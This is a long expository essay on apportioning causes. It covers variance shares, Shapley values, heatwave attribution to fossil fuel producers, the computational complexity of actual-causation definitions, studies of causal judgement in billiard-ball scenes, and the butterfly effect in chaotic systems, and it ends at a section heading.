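E[y | x₁] is the average output when we hold x₁ fixed and let x₂ vary. S₁ measures how much that average varies with x₁, as a fraction of all the variation in y. S₁₂ is the share due to the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

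For the product y = x₁x₂ of two independent inputs, the average output at a given x₁ is x₁ times the mean of x₂. If both inputs have mean μ and variance σ², the variance of y is the sum of μ²σ² from x₁, μ²σ² from x₂ and σ⁴ from their interaction. When every value in the inputs' range is equally likely, that range determines μ and σ², and therefore each share.

| Range of both inputs | μ | σ² | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Share of the interaction |
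|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| 1 to 2 | 3/2 | 1/12 | 27/55 | 27/55 | 1/55 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two analysts can analyse the same equation correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the interaction. One who studies inputs between 1 and 2 will conclude that it is negligible, and one who studies inputs between −1 and 1 will conclude that nothing else matters.

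Lewontin objected that dividing variance confuses the rule with the range. He called the rule the norm of reaction, a table or graph that gives the phenotype (the observable trait) for every combination of genotype and environment. If we treat x₁ as the genotype and x₂ as the environment, the norm of reaction for the product is a set of straight lines through zero, one for each genotype, with slope x₁. On the range from −1 to 1 the lines cross, much like those in one of Lewontin's own diagrams, so a genotype that does best in one environment does worst in another, and neither genotype nor environment has any effect on average. But a population that occupies only part of that range can show large separate effects of genotype and environment and almost no interaction between them.

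Real organisms can behave like this. Lewontin redrew data from 1944 on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the lines for different genotypes crossed.

Variance shares also mislead people who expect the variation to shrink when they remove one of its sources. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the variance of the product is 7/144, or about 0.049. If we fix x₁ at 1, y equals x₂, and the variance rises to 1/12, or about 0.083. Lewontin made the same point about populations, where putting everyone in the same environment can increase the differences between people if their genes matter more in that environment.

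The shares also depend on how common each factor is. Suppose a fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and that, independently, a match is struck on 1% of occasions and oxygen is present on 99%. The match then accounts for about 99% of the variance, the oxygen for 0.01% and the interaction for 1%. In a laboratory chamber where oxygen is present on 1% of occasions and technicians strike a match on 99%, the match and the oxygen swap shares. Variance shares therefore agree with the ordinary habit of blaming the match, largely because both single out the rarer factor.

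In Lewontin's most troubling case, genes and environment are not independent. Genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. An analysis of variance would count the resulting income differences as heritable, although they would disappear if employers stopped discriminating.

Lewontin accepted variance shares as a guide to causes only when genes and environment simply add. Every genotype then gains the same amount from a better environment, so the average gain doesn't depend on the mix of genotypes in the population. In other cases he saw only a few narrow uses for the analysis, such as predicting how fast selection will change a population, and suggested that scientists "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

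### The Shapley value

Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%, and variance shares leave a remainder for the interaction. The Shapley value has neither feature. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician and economist, introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than apart. To apply it to causes, we start with every factor at its baseline and switch the factors to their actual values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the outcome. We then repeat this for every possible order and average the results. For factor i among n factors, the average is

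φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors. |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the outcome when only the factors in S have their actual values.

Smoking and asbestos exposure can be added in only two orders. The baseline is a non-smoker who never worked with asbestos, and the quantity to divide is the increase of 591 in the death rate, from 11 to 602.

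| Order | Credited to smoking | Credited to asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 123 − 11 = 112 | 602 − 123 = 479 |
| Asbestos first | 602 − 58 = 544 | 58 − 11 = 47 |
| Average | 328 | 263 |
| Share of the 591 | 55.5% | 44.5% |

The shares now add up to 100%. The method assigns smoking the 112 deaths that required only smoking, asbestos the 47 that required only asbestos, and each exposure half of the 432 that required both.

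Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole change. Factors that play identical roles must get equal shares, and a factor that never changes anything must get nothing. If we add two outcomes, each factor's share of the total must equal the sum of its two separate shares. These are attractive requirements for a fair division, but they don't establish that half of the 432 deaths were due to smoking in any sense that a more detailed study of the lungs could confirm.

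The order of the factors matters most here. For an insulator who smoked for ten years before taking the job, following the order of exposure gives smoking 112 of the 591, or 19%, and asbestos 81%. The opposite order gives smoking 92%. Averaging the two results is a compromise that an employer and a tobacco company would each have grounds to reject.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If we compare the insulator with a smoker who never handled asbestos, asbestos accounts for the entire difference of 479 because both people smoke. The scale matters too. If we divide the logarithm of the death rate, which treats the exposures as multipliers, smoking's share rises from 55.5% to about 59%.

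For the lamp with three switches up and a baseline of all switches down, the Shapley value is one-third for each switch under all four wirings. This division is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish the AND lamp, where flipping any one switch would have turned off the light, from the OR lamp, where no switch alone could have done so. The degree of responsibility, described earlier, does distinguish them, but its shares needn't add up to 1.

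### Dividing a heatwave among emitters

Climate scientists have recently had to choose between these methods because people harmed by extreme weather are suing fossil fuel companies. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much economic damage from extreme heat each of 111 large producers had caused between 1991 and 2020. They applied the but-for test by simulating the climate with all emissions, then again without one company's emissions. They then used statistical models to estimate how the difference in global temperature changed the five hottest days of each year in each region, and how much economic growth was lost as a result.

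By this method, Chevron's emissions caused $1.98 trillion in losses (90% range $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion), and the 111 producers together caused about $28 trillion.

Removing one factor at a time gave shares that added up to 170% for lung cancer, but the method counts few losses twice when applied to companies' emissions. Callahan and Mankin estimate losses of about $14 trillion for the investor-owned companies and $14 trillion for the state-owned ones, which together match the $28 trillion for all of them. They also found that losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, at about $834 billion for each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850. Because the effects nearly add, the order in which we remove the companies matters little. The start date matters more, and we can't use the climate model to decide which date is right. An emitter responsible for 5% of emissions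 caused losses of $4.2 trillion if we count from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first reported successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990.

*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) studied 213 heatwaves and 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. It treated a heatwave's temperature as rising linearly with global temperature, so the companies' contributions in degrees can be added together. Climate change made the median heatwave of the 2010s hotter by 1.68 °C. The 14 largest producers account for 0.47 °C of that, and the other 166 for 0.38 °C.

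The probability of a heatwave doesn't follow a straight line, and removing a company can give a very different answer from adding it. If P(T) is the probability at global warming T, and t is the warming due to one company, the two calculations are

Remove one: P(T) − P(T − t)

Add one: P(T₀ + t) − P(T₀)

where T₀ is the warming that would remain without any of the 180 producers. Quilcaille and colleagues expected the true contribution to lie between the two, so they averaged them.

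Suppose a heatwave has a 1% chance without the emissions of either of two companies, 3% with one company's emissions and 9% with both. Removing either company lowers the chance from 9% to 3%, or 6 percentage points, so the two reductions add up to 12 points, although the total rise was only 8. Adding either company alone raises the chance by 2 points, which makes 4 in all. Averaging the two figures gives each company 4 points, which add up to the total of 8. With two companies, this average is exactly the Shapley value.

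With more than two companies, the average isn't a full Shapley calculation, because it uses only the first and last places in the order. If a third company triples the chance again, to 27%, removing any one company lowers it by 18 points, while adding one alone raises it by 2. The average is 10 points each, or 30 in total, but the actual rise is only 26. Quilcaille and colleagues therefore checked whether their calculated contributions added up to the actual probability. The totals matched, within the margin of error, for every heatwave except one in Cyprus, which the researchers dropped. This is good evidence that the average works as an accounting method for these heatwaves, though the individual shares might still differ from the full Shapley values.

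The paper's most striking result is less secure. It credits even Elgaugol, the smallest producer by emissions, with making 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, and concludes that its emissions alone would have made those heatwaves possible. But each figure averages two calculations, and one of them removes the company from a world that the other emitters have already warmed. Suppose a heatwave had a one-in-a-billion chance before industrialisation. If removing the company today would lower the chance by 1 in 10,000, while adding it alone would have raised the chance by almost nothing, the average is 1 in 20,000. That is 50,000 times the original probability, but the company could not have caused that increase without the other emitters.

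Both studies also required a choice about who counts as an emitter. They attribute the emissions from burning fuel to the producers that sold it. We could instead attribute the same tonne of carbon dioxide to the driver who burned the fuel or to the country where the driver lives, and either would pass the but-for test as well as the producer does. In Scientific American, Quilcaille said, "I cannot as a scientist assign legal responsibilities for these events".

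### Is the division meaningless or a useful convention?

Northcott reports a consensus among biologists that it is meaningless to credit genes or environment with a particular share of one individual's trait. He disagrees. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference between the outcome with the cause and the outcome with some specified alternative, while everything else stays the same:

strength of C = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

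C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative level and W is the background. In the plant example, a plant of the best breed with the best fertiliser is 85 units tall. Its fertiliser added 30 units compared with the middle fertiliser, and its breed added 5 compared with the middle breed. Northcott suspects that biologists consider it meaningless to ask how much each factor contributed to a single plant's height because they implicitly compare the plant with one that has no genes, or no environment, and would not grow at all. On that comparison, each factor accounts for all 85 units. The question has a clear answer once someone names a more useful alternative.

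Northcott (2006) uses essentially the same formula to reject Sober's view that different sciences apportion causal responsibility differently. On his account, a physicist studying a particle and a biologist studying a plant apply the same principle.

This is a good reply to the charge of meaninglessness, but it doesn't divide the outcome among its causes. The 30 and the 5 add up to the 35 units that separate this plant from the middle one only because Northcott's invented figures contain no interaction. For the insulators, the same formula gives 544 for smoking and 479 for asbestos, which can't both be portions of 602 because they add up to 1,023. Lewontin's objection to dividing an individual outcome still holds, though his opponents are right that each cause can have a definite strength.

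Lawyers and moral philosophers still have a practical reason to divide an outcome among its causes. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld asks whether courts could apportion liability by comparing causes, and finds that "A was a more important cause of C than was B" has several meanings. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes that people can be partly responsible for an outcome in line with their partial causal contribution to it. This requires a measure of contribution, and when causes interact, someone has to choose which measure to use.

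The best choice depends on the purpose. A health agency with the money to remove one exposure should compare 544 deaths with 479, even though they add up to more than the total. A court that orders a tobacco company and an asbestos employer to share one bill needs shares that add up to the bill. The death rates don't determine how to split the 432 joint deaths. The court could split them equally, as the Shapley value does, or assign more of them to whichever party knew of the danger and hid it.

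## What changes as the number of interacting parts grows

Smoking and asbestos combine in only four ways, so four death rates are enough to show how they interact. Tests that are easy to apply to two or three factors soon become impractical as the number of factors grows. Their results often become less useful too, because the tests find either a great many causes or none.

### Counting the tests

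Suppose a lamp is lit with all *n* of its switches up, and we want to know which switches keep it lit. Lowering one switch at a time takes *n* tests. Lowering every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tests, and lowering every subset takes 2ⁿ, counting the empty one.

| Switches | Lower one | Lower two | Lower any subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | 55 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
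| 101 | 101 | 5,050 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

Testing the removal of each part on its own takes little computation at any size, but testing every subset soon becomes infeasible. For 101 switches, a computer that tried a billion subsets every second would need about 80 trillion years. An exact Shapley value generally needs the outcome for every subset, so the computation it requires grows with the number of subsets.

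Tests that change only some of the parts can also fail to detect any part's influence. Suppose a lamp is on whenever at least one of its 101 switches is up. If all the switches start up, an experimenter can lower any 100 of them and the light will stay on. Of the roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ subsets of switches the experimenter could lower, only the full set turns it off.

### Counting the causes

Each of the 462 sets of six voters in the 11–0 vote is a minimal sufficient set. With 101 voters, any 51 votes are enough, which gives about 2 × 10²⁹ such sets. Listing them at a billion per second would take about six trillion years, but the phrase "any 51 of the 101 votes" describes them all because the voters are interchangeable. A huge number of causes is hard to explain only if no short rule generates them.

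Most wirings have no short rule. Suppose we choose a wiring at random by tossing a coin for each of the 2ⁿ settings to decide whether the lamp is lit or dark. Flipping any one switch changes the current setting to another, whose coin came up the other way with probability 1/2, so each switch has probability 1/2 of being a but-for cause. These chances are independent because each flip leads to a different setting with its own coin. On average, *n*/2 switches are but-for causes, and with 100 switches the number will usually be between 40 and 60.

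For a lamp with *n* switches, the chance that exactly one passes the but-for test is *n*/2ⁿ. It falls from 37.5% for three switches to about 1% for ten and about 1 in 52,000 for twenty, so a single but-for cause is rare for large lamps.

An explanation that lists enough switch settings to guarantee the light is even longer. A set that leaves out *k* switches is sufficient only if the lamp stays lit in all 2ᵏ settings of those switches. One of these is the actual setting, and in each of the others the lamp has an even chance of being dark. With 100 switches, we should expect about 120 sufficient sets that leave out four switches, but only 0.035 that leave out five. Almost any complete explanation of why this lamp is lit must therefore mention at least 96 of its 100 switches.

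People don't wire lamps at random, so these figures describe a typical wiring among all the possible ones, not a typical appliance. Engineers usually take some trouble to keep most parts of a machine from interacting.

### Miao's case against actual causes

Miao's doubts about actual causes in complex systems rest on the number of possible wirings. The argument has six steps.

1. We know everything relevant about a lamp with *n* switches, including its wiring and the position of each switch.
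2. A wiring assigns lit or dark to each of 2ⁿ settings, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible wirings. Each can be in any of the 2ⁿ settings, which makes 2^(2ⁿ + n) situations.
3. Anyone who thinks that each situation has a fixed set of actual causes needs a general procedure for finding it. Nobody can settle so many situations case by case.
4. Intuition can't do the job. People may give inconsistent answers, and even consistent ones would tell us less about the wiring than the table of settings does.
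5. Adding variables for intermediate steps doesn't help, because the lamp has a single function from switches to light and we shouldn't invent steps inside it.
6. The full model already answers every "what if" question.

Miao concludes that searching for "the actual causes" is a rough mental shortcut that fails in complex systems, and that scientists lose nothing by dropping it and should instead model how the outputs depend on the inputs. Miao acknowledges that people still use actual causes to assign blame or legal responsibility, but thinks the full model would serve them better there too, because it leaves more theories of responsibility open.

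The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of switches. Three switches give 2,048 situations, four give about a million, five give 137 billion and ten give about 10³¹¹. Many of these differ only in how the switches are named or which position is called "up", but with ten switches each situation has at most 3.7 billion such copies, so more than 10³⁰¹ different situations remain. Most of the cases that philosophers argue about have two or three inputs.

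The fifth step limits the argument's scope. Miao objects to hypothetical intermediate steps, but many systems have real ones, such as Suzy's rock hitting the bottle or a current passing through a junction box. Two boxes with identical tables can work differently inside, and people may reasonably name different causes for their outputs. The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose inputs determine the output in one step, such as a vote count.

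The sixth step is true but less useful than it seems. The model can be used to answer any particular "what if" question, but a person who wants to turn off the lamp needs to know which question to ask. Finding a small set of switches that would turn it off can require searching through the same enormous number of subsets. If the wiring is random, the model is also no shorter than its table, which has 2¹⁰⁰ rows and is too long to print.

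Miao also proposes a reason why people name causes. Software that stores many versions of a file often saves one version in full and only the changes for the rest. Similarly, a speaker who names a cause mentions only what differs from the normal situation, which keeps the message short when one or two things have changed. But if 40 of 100 switches are out of their usual positions, the message has to list all 40.

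### General procedures that disagree

Miao's demand for a general procedure is easy to meet. The but-for test, the NESS test and Halpern's definitions each cover every wiring and every setting, just as the rules of long multiplication cover numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. But it is hard to choose between them when they give different answers, because nobody's intuition can settle which is right for a wiring with 50 switches.

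In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) object that researchers define actual causation to fit known examples, then revise the definition when someone finds a counterexample. This gives little reason to trust the definition on systems unlike the examples. Albantakis and colleagues instead start from general principles taken from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. One principle is that an event has at most one actual cause, although that cause can consist of several parts acting together.

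Their method asks how much the outcome reveals about each set of inputs. Suppose an OR lamp has two switches, both up, and that all four settings were equally likely beforehand. The lamp is lit in three of the four settings, and switch 1 is up in two of those three. Learning that the lamp is lit therefore raises the probability that switch 1 is up from 1/2 to 2/3. The score is the logarithm, to base 2, of the ratio between these probabilities:

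log₂[(2/3) / (1/2)] = 0.415 bits

The set with the highest score is the cause. If a set and a larger set containing it have the same score, the smaller one is the cause under the minimality rule. Each of the two switches scores 0.415, and so does the pair. The minimality rule excludes the pair but does not decide between the switches. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that one of them is the cause and that it is undetermined which.

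By Bayes' rule, the same ratio equals the probability of light given the set, divided by the overall probability of light, so it is highest when the set guarantees the light. For a single outcome of a deterministic system, the cause is therefore always a minimal sufficient set. If there are several such sets, the method does not determine which one is the cause. The table shows the method applied to three switches that are all up and to the 11–0 vote.

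| System | Probability of the outcome | The one cause | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 7/8 | one switch, undetermined which of 3 | 0.19 |
| AND | 1/8 | all three switches together | 3 |
| Parity | 1/2 | all three switches together | 1 |
| Majority | 1/2 | a pair of switches, undetermined which of 3 | 1 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/2 | six votes, undetermined which of 462 sets | 1 |

The account still gives each event one cause, but it doesn't determine which of 462 sets is the cause of the 11–0 vote. With 101 voters there are about 2 × 10²⁹ candidates. Ties can also occur when the switches aren't identical. If a lamp lights when switch 1 is up or when switches 2 and 3 are both up, and all three are up, the account doesn't determine whether the cause is switch 1 or the pair.

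These results are nearly the reverse of those from Halpern's modified definition, under which the cause is all three switches together for the OR lamp and each switch separately for the AND lamp. Both definitions are precise and apply to every wiring. Halpern's picks out the smallest change that would have turned the light off, while the other picks out the smallest set of switches that guarantees it stays on. A general algorithm therefore meets Miao's demand only for someone who has already decided which of these they mean by "the cause".

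### How hard the definitions are to compute

Anyone who has chosen a definition still has to do the computation it requires. A problem is in the class NP if the evidence for a "yes" answer is quick to check, even though finding that evidence may take a long search. Similarly, anyone can see at a glance whether the pieces of a finished jigsaw puzzle fit, though assembling it takes much longer.

Halpern's modified definition of causation lets us check with a single run of the model whether a factor matters once certain variables are frozen. Finding the right variables to freeze may require searching up to 2ⁿ sets, where n is the number of variables. The minimality clause adds a task of the opposite kind, confirming that no smaller set of factors would do. Halpern showed in 2015 that deciding whether a set of factors is a cause is complete for the class DP, meaning it is at least as hard as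 any other problem in the class. Each problem in DP combines one question of each kind. For a single factor, minimality holds automatically, and the problem is NP-complete.

The 2005 definition is harder still to apply. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and Ivrii, 2017) shows that deciding causality under it is complete for a higher class, D₂ᴾ. The definition's sufficiency clause must hold for every part of the background change, so even checking a proposed answer can require a search. All known methods for these problems take exponential time in the worst case. A fast method for any of them would prove that P equals NP, a major open question in mathematics.

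These results concern the worst case. Counting is enough to find the causes of a 101–0 vote, because every vote affects the outcome in the same way. For an irregular system, the exact answer may be infeasible to compute even though the model is completely known and each run takes a fraction of a second.

### Sampling instead of searching

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the search. Applying Halpern's definition means determining whether *any* choice of frozen variables reveals that the outcome depends on the factor. The new method instead measures the average dependence across random choices. A computer randomly draws a set of factors to test and a set of variables to freeze, then runs the model once with the factors at their actual values and once with different values. It compares the outcomes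 and repeats the process many times, giving each factor a score rather than a yes or no.

One example is a bank that checks credit only for men, approves those who pass, and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would also have rejected a man with her credit or a woman with good credit. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that she never failed a check, and then her gender makes the difference. In a version where the bank follows its policy only most of the time, the sampling method gives her gender a score of 0.263 and her credit 0.199.

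On a scaled-up version of the rock-throwing story, with an hour of computing on cheap hardware, the exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling reached between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. Sampling identified the right causes at least 85% of the time up to about 60 variables according to one of the paper's figures, and up to 89 according to another. The method also handles outcomes that vary by degree. In an epidemic model where the but-for test could not separate lockdowns from masks, it assigned lockdowns about twice as much responsibility for the outcome as masks.

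The method is not guaranteed to find a cause. If only a few choices of variables reveal a dependence, random draws can miss them, and Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case can take as much computation as the full search. For example, the OR lamp with 100 switches up goes off only when all 100 are lowered. If the computer tosses a coin for each switch, the chance of lowering them all is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so in practice the light will never go off. If it first picks how many switches to lower, with every number from 1 to 100 equally likely, it lowers all of them about once in 100 draws. On a majority lamp with 101 switches up, even the coin-tossing method turns off the light about half the time.

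The scaled-up rock-throwing test was also favourable because, in that family of models, a larger set of frozen variables reveals a dependence whenever a smaller one does. The researchers could therefore use small sets without losing much accuracy, but that shortcut isn't available in a system with tangled interactions.

The scores also depend on the analyst's choices. If the computer is not allowed to freeze the failed check, Alice's credit scores 0.240 and her gender 0.210, which reverses the ranking. In another example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, and another shoots a hole in the canteen before the traveller can drink. The traveller dies of thirst. In one version, the poisoner still scores 1/8, against 1/2 for the shooter, although the poison played no part in the death. Urbaniak and colleagues explain this as a by-product of averaging over what the shooter might have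 done. The method also needs a correct causal model to begin with.

### Watching twelve billiard balls

People make causal judgements without running 2ⁿ tests. According to the counterfactual simulation model, which Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues published in 2021, people judge physical events by replaying them in their heads with something changed. Suppose ball A hits ball B, which then rolls through a gate. The model separates whether B would have gone through without A from whether A affected how B went through. The answer to the second question depends on whether B's path would change at all if A were moved very slightly. The model fitted people's judgements well in scenes with two or three balls.

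For *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg (2026) made 20 short videos, four each with 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 balls. In every video, ball B went through a gate. Fifty people watched all the videos and rated whether B would have gone through without A. A second group of fifty rated whether A influenced how B went through, and a third rated whether A caused B to go through. The ratings ran from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely yes"), with 50 for "unsure". The researchers converted each rating to a certainty score, from 0 at the midpoint to 100 at either end.

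| Question | Certainty with 2 balls | Certainty with 12 balls |
|---|---|---|
| Would B have gone through without A? | 89.8 | 62.1 |
| Did A influence how B went through? | 86.8 | 78.2 |

Certainty fell for both questions. The drop looks much larger for the first, but the difference in slope was not statistically reliable. The evidence is firmer that people were less sure overall about what would have happened without A than about whether A had an influence.

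Lu and colleagues expected this because imagining the scene without A is much more work than deciding whether A influenced B. The viewer has to imagine new paths for several balls at once, and small early errors grow with each collision. Another ball might also have knocked B through the gate if A had not. To decide whether A influenced B, the viewer only has to notice whether A touched B, either directly or through other balls.

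As the scenes grew more complex, viewers who were asked what would have happened without A seem to have increasingly answered whether a chain of contacts ran from A to B. Their answers drifted away from the computer simulation, while their answers about influence stayed close to it. The average answers to the two questions also became almost perfectly correlated, although the two were only weakly related in the simulation.

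Contacts also best explained the third group's ratings of whether A *caused* B to go through. When the researchers predicted these ratings from the first two groups' answers, the answers about influence had a weight of 0.72 and those about what would have happened without A had a weight of 0.19. A model that used only influence best fitted the ratings of 29 of the 50 people in the third group. A model that used only what would have happened without A was best for 12, and a model that used both was best for 9.

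Checking whether A touched B is a sensible shortcut for judging whether A made a difference to B going through the gate. In a large number of randomly generated scenes, the answers to the two questions were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.69. The videos in the study were deliberately chosen so that the answers differed. The shortcut fails when A touches B but another ball would have sent B through the gate anyway. It also doesn't single out one cause in a chain of collisions, since every ball in the chain passes the contact test.

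Lu and colleagues describe their evidence for the shift as exploratory. Four videos at each level were too few to analyse the levels separately, so they compared overlapping groups of twelve. Adding balls also changes several things at once, including the number of collisions, the length of the chain from A to B and the number of backups, so the experiments can't show which change made the judgements harder.

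### A thousand inputs that are easy to explain

A system with many inputs is still easy to explain if their effects add. Suppose a shopper buys 1,000 items. Removing any one of them lowers the bill by its price, whatever else is in the basket, so testing the removal of each item on its own explains the bill completely. If a television accounts for most of the bill, "the television" is a good answer to why it is so high.

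Interactions are also manageable if they stay within small groups. Thirty switches that all control one lamp have about a billion settings. If the thirty switches instead control ten separate lamps, with three switches per lamp, we need to test only eight settings per lamp, or 80 in total. The difficulty depends less on how many parts a system has than on how many of them jointly affect the same outcome.

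Redundancy can return even when the inputs simply add up. Suppose an account holds £900 and its owner makes 1,000 purchases of £1 each, which leaves it £100 overdrawn. The balance is easy to explain because each purchase lowered it by £1. It is harder to explain why the account is overdrawn, because any 901 of the purchases would have been enough. That makes about 7 × 10¹³⁸ minimal sufficient sets, and no single purchase passes the but-for test. The owner will probably blame the 901st purchase, because it took the balance below zero, but without it the account would still have ended up £99 overdrawn.

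## Chaotic systems, where any small change can alter the outcome

The lamp and the overdrawn account were hard to explain because many inputs shared one outcome. A chaotic system can be just as hard to explain even if it consists of only two numbers and a short rule. When every switch of an OR lamp is up, no single change makes a difference, but in a chaotic system almost any change can alter the outcome if we wait long enough.

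### Stretching, cutting and stacking

A chaotic system is deterministic, but two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. A chaotic rule makes differences grow and also folds the possible states back on top of one another, so rough knowledge of the starting state eventually becomes useless for prediction. Without folding, differences can grow while rough predictions still work. If two savings accounts start at 100 and 101 and both earn 1% a month, the gap between them doubles about every 70 months, but the second account always stays 1% ahead. Roughly knowing the starting balances is therefore enough to roughly know the later ones.

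The baker's map is a simple example, which Park (2023), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, uses to study what chaos does to causes. It takes its name from kneading dough. The state is a point in a square with sides of 1, x being its distance from the left edge and y its height. At each step we flatten the square to twice its width and half its height, cut it down the middle and stack the right half on the left:

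- If x is less than ½, the point moves to (2x, y/2).
- Otherwise, it moves to (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2).

A point is in the top half of the square after n steps exactly when it was in the right half one step earlier. If we write x in binary, the right half contains the points whose x has 1 as its first digit after the binary point. Each step deletes that digit and moves the others one place to the left. So a point is in the top half after n steps exactly when the nth binary digit of its starting x is 1, whatever its starting height.

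For example, 0.3 begins 0.01001100110 in binary. Points that start at x = 0.3 and x = 0.3005 are in the same half for ten steps, but at the eleventh the first lands in the bottom half and the second in the top. Moving the starting x by 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005, always reverses the result of the eleventh step, while moving it by twice as much never does. Someone who doesn't know x to within about 0.0005 can say very little about where the point will be by then.

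| What we know about the starting x | Chance of the top half after 2 steps | Chance of the top half after 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% |
| between 0.3 and 0.4 | 100% | 49.9% |
| between 0.30 and 0.31 | 100% | 48.8% |
| between 0.3000 and 0.3001 | 100% | 0% |

The middle rows show a property called mixing. The physicist J. W. Gibbs compared it to a drop of ink in a glass of water, which ends up spread evenly through the glass wherever it started. After eleven steps, the strip of points between 0.3 and 0.4 has become about 205 thin layers, spread almost evenly from the bottom of the square to the top. In general, a system is mixing if, for any starting region A and any later region B,

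P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t grows.

After enough time, knowing that a mixing system started in region A doesn't help us determine whether it is now in region B. Mixing describes whole regions of points, unlike sensitive dependence, which describes pairs of exact points.

### The butterfly

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked in a 1972 talk whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, left the question open, though people often retell the story as if he had answered yes. He began with two warnings. If one flap can help to produce a tornado, so can every earlier and later flap, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of more powerful creatures, including people. And if a flap can help to produce a tornado, it can equally well help to prevent one. Lorenz suggested that over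 the years such tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

Lorenz asked whether two weather situations that differ only by one butterfly's influence would eventually differ by a tornado. Nobody can test this on the atmosphere itself, because once it has been disturbed, there is no way to see what it would have done otherwise. Meteorologists instead run a computer model twice from slightly different starting points. In such simulations, small errors in the large-scale weather pattern doubled in about three days, while errors in details such as the positions of individual clouds doubled within hours. Lorenz thought, with less confidence, that errors in the details spread to the large-scale pattern within a day or so. If so, halving the errors in the details would extend a forecast by only a few hours, just as halving the uncertainty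 about x on the baker's map extends a prediction by only one step.

Lorenz had two doubts about the butterfly. Its influence starts in a very small volume and might spread only if the surrounding air is turbulent. Brazil and Texas are also in opposite hemispheres, and a disturbance might travel thousands of miles without crossing the equator. Park reports that weather models far more complex than Lorenz's early ones still behave chaotically, so the general instability is fairly well supported, but this doesn't mean that every butterfly matters. Even on the baker's map, changing only the starting height never affects which half the point lands in.

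### Two tests that disagree

Suppose a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, the weather is chaotic enough for the flap to matter, and a tornado strikes a Texas town some weeks later. Two common tests of causation give different results on whether the flap caused the tornado.

The but-for test tends to count the butterfly's flap as a cause of the tornado. The butterfly could have kept still in countless slightly different ways, each giving a different exact state. Because of mixing, these states lead to every kind of weather in the usual proportions. If the chance of a tornado in that town on that day is normally 1 in 10,000, about 9,999 in 10,000 of these states lead to no tornado, so without the flap the tornado would very probably not have happened.

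The second test asks whether the flap made the tornado more likely. The ways of flapping are as varied as the ways of keeping still, and they scatter just as widely, so about 1 in 10,000 of them lead to a tornado too. Even if k, the state of the rest of the atmosphere, stays exactly as it was,

P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado).

The two results are compatible because the but-for test starts from the knowledge that the tornado happened. This exact flap was one of the rare ones that lead to a tornado. With any change to it, even a slightly different flap, a tornado would be as unlikely as usual. Park compares this to rolling the dice again.

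Philosophers already knew of cases where the tests disagree in the opposite direction. A rooster's crow makes it more likely that the sun is about to rise, but silencing the rooster wouldn't stop the sunrise. In a later, longer version of the paper, Park also contrasts the flap with a sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas.

| Earlier event | Later event | Does it make the later event more likely? | Would the later event have happened without it? |
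|---|---|---|---|
| Striking a match | Fire | yes | no |
| Rooster's crow | Sunrise | yes | yes |
| Sneeze in London moments before | Tornado in Texas | no | yes |
| Butterfly's flap weeks before | Tornado in Texas | no | very probably not |

The parity lamp resembles the butterfly case in that flipping any switch changes the light, even though raising a switch has no effect on average. But once we know the positions of the other switches, we can tell from that switch whether the light is on. Knowing everything else about the atmosphere doesn't make the flap informative in the same way, because "the butterfly flapped" is too rough a description of what it did.

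Under the but-for test, the flap is a cause of rare weather but not of ordinary weather, even though its physical influence on both is the same. Sunshine in the Sahara, for example, is so common that it would probably have occurred without the flap.

### Does the flap cause the tornado?

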